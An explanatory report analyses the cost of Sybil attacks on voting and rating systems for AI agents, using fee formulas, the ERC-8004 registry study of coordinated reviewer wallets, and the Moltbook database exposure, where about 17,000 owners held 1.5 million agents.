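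Longer calculations raise the cost for honest agents as well as attackers. To make each false identity cost the attacker $1, an honest agent would have to compute for about 18 days before it could vote. The scheme is more effective against very large numbers of identities. A million would require about 143,000 cores running at once, which is hard to arrange and to hide from a cloud provider.

### Why a rising fee depends on linking identities

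A fee that rises with the number of identities an owner holds could stop her from splitting her stake. Suppose the first identity costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. A thousand identities then cost 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 cents, or $5,005.

The organiser can charge this only if she knows that all thousand identities have the same owner. If each looks like somebody's first identity, the owner pays one cent a thousand times, or $10. Partial knowledge helps the organiser only a little. If the owner can make the identities look like 100 people with ten each, she pays 55 cents per apparent person, or $55.

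Johnson recommends charging for registration at the operator level, which has the same requirement. An organiser who can meet that requirement could pool the owner's votes instead.

An organiser could instead raise the fee for everyone as more identities register, which requires no linking. But this favours whoever registers first. Suppose the first identity costs one cent and each later one costs a cent more than the one before. An attacker who registers 1,001 identities before anyone else pays about $5,015. The next 1,000 honest voters would pay about $15,015 between them, and many would presumably stay away.

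### The price that would deter an attacker

An organiser who can't link identities has to charge the same fee for each one. The closed form for splitting shows how high that fee must be. Without a shared cost, a budget of a tokens buys at most a/(2√c) votes under the square-root rule. If honest voters cast H votes in total, an attacker needs

a = 2H√c

tokens to match them. Suppose capturing the vote is worth S tokens to her. The attack costs at least as much as it gains if 2H√c ≥ S, which means that

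c ≥ (S / 2H)².

If 1,000 honest voters each hold 100 tokens, each casts 10 votes and H is 10,000. The next table shows the fee that would deter an attacker.

| Value of capturing the vote (tokens) | Required cost per identity (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 |

The fee per identity needed to deter the attack grows with the square of the prize, because raising the fee a hundredfold makes the attack only ten times as expensive. For a prize of a million tokens, the fee is 25 times an honest voter's whole balance.

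Low turnout raises the required fee, just as a larger prize does. If only 50 of the 1,000 voters take part, H falls to 500, and protecting a prize of 100,000 tokens requires a fee of 10,000 tokens.

In the Uniswap replay by Bennett and colleagues, an attacker needed about $75,000 when each wallet cost roughly 28 cents. Each wallet would have to cost about $5,000 for the attack to require $10 million.

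The table also assumes that honest voters don't pay the fee out of their 100 tokens. If they do, each has only 100 − c left to vote with, and the attacker needs 2,000 × √(c(100 − c)) tokens to match them. This amount peaks at 100,000 tokens, when c is 50. No fee can therefore protect a prize worth more than all the honest voters' tokens combined, and protecting a prize of that value takes half of their tokens. Under one token, one vote, the attacker would also have to spend 100,000 tokens, but nobody would pay a fee. Waiving the fee for each person's first identity would avoid this problem, but the organiser would have to know which identity is each person's first.

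The formula also overstates the attacker's cost if she can sell her tokens afterwards, because it counts her whole budget as lost. Suppose c is 25 and she can raise enough capital to put 100 tokens in each of 1,000 wallets. She casts 10,000 votes and pays 25,000 tokens in fees, but still owns the other 100,000 tokens. If they keep their price, she makes a profit of 75,000 tokens on a prize of 100,000. With more capital, she could cast the same number of votes from fewer wallets and pay less in fees.

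If every identity comes with a new allowance, an attacker needs about N identities to match N honest voters. To make the attack unprofitable, the fee per identity must be at least S/N, where S is the value of the prize. For a $100,000 prize and 1,000 honest voters, that is $100 each, so the honest voters would pay $100,000 in total, as much as the prize is worth.

### Coordinated wallets on the agent registries

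These calculations assume that people will create false identities when doing so is cheap. The best evidence comes from the ERC-8004 registries, where Xiong and colleagues studied every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find coordinated reviewers, they identified the account that first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, then traced these funders back to a common source. If A funded B and B funded C, both B and C belonged to A's group. They left out funders that were programs and merged groups that used the same address on different blockchains.

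| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A case on Base resembles the attack by copies in the earlier examples. One operator funded 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents the top score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. At the median fee on Base, the 800 ratings would have cost about $2.

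BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers. One funder financed 20 of them, and those 20 wrote about three-quarters of the chain's ratings. The registry doesn't limit how many ratings a wallet can post, so flooding it with ratings doesn't require many identities.

Reviewers can try to show that they are real customers by attaching proof that they paid the agent they are rating, but few did. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. On Ethereum, only two ratings declared a payment, and both came from flagged reviewers.

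The registry doesn't check these proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything. Many of the payments on Base did take place, but nearly all went into one shared escrow account, so the payment record alone doesn't show which agent received the money. Even a verified payment would be weak evidence of independence, because an operator can pay her own agent and get most of the money back.

A common funder suggests that wallets are coordinated but doesn't prove it. An exchange may send the first money to the wallets of thousands of unrelated customers, and some platforms register identities on behalf of others. Xiong and colleagues found one account on Base that had received 6,975 agent identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses. The method can also miss an operator who funds every wallet from a separate source, though this would raise her costs. If each separate source added $1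 to the price of a wallet, the 80 wallets on Base would have cost $80 more.

The registries show that false identities are cheap and that people create them in bulk, often without hiding the connection between them. They don't show that anyone has captured a vote this way, and Xiong and colleagues did not study whether the false ratings caused anyone a loss. There was also little to win, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents, among those whose payments the researchers could trace.

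### Moltbook's agents and their owners

In late January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that a configuration mistake had left the database of Moltbook, the social network for agents, open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Fortune (2026) reported the finding on 2 February.

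Wiz explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site did not limit how fast agents could be registered. The site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. This is strong evidence that another identity cost close to nothing.

The investigation also shows that the agents could be traced to their owners to some extent. Profiles publicly displayed owners' Twitter handles, and the company's records linked agents to owners, so Moltbook could have pooled votes by owner straight away. But its records identified owners by details such as email addresses and social media accounts. One person can have several of each, so fewer than 17,000 people may have been behind the agents.

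In early February 2026, the site added a CAPTCHA to verify agents, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). If such a test only checks that an account belongs to a program, it doesn't limit how many programs one person can run.

Agents on Moltbook can upvote posts, which affects how prominently the posts appear. *Form Without Function* (2026) counts about 3.2 million upvotes on posts, roughly two for each of the 1.5 million agents, although the two figures may cover different periods. More than half of the posts had no upvotes, so a single vote was enough to lift a post above them. The most popular post had 7,858, fewer than a fleet of 8,000 agents could have provided. Large fleets could have dominated the rankings, but these totals don't show whether any did. The early figures are even harder to interpret because, according to Wiz, outsiders could have tampered with votes while the database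 was exposed.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found groups of coordinated accounts on Moltbook, several of which promoted cryptocurrency tokens. More than half of the 137,485 posts it examined mentioned cryptocurrency, but these posts received lower scores than others. The operators seem to have used their extra agents mainly to publish more posts, and either didn't vote with them in large numbers or did so ineffectively.
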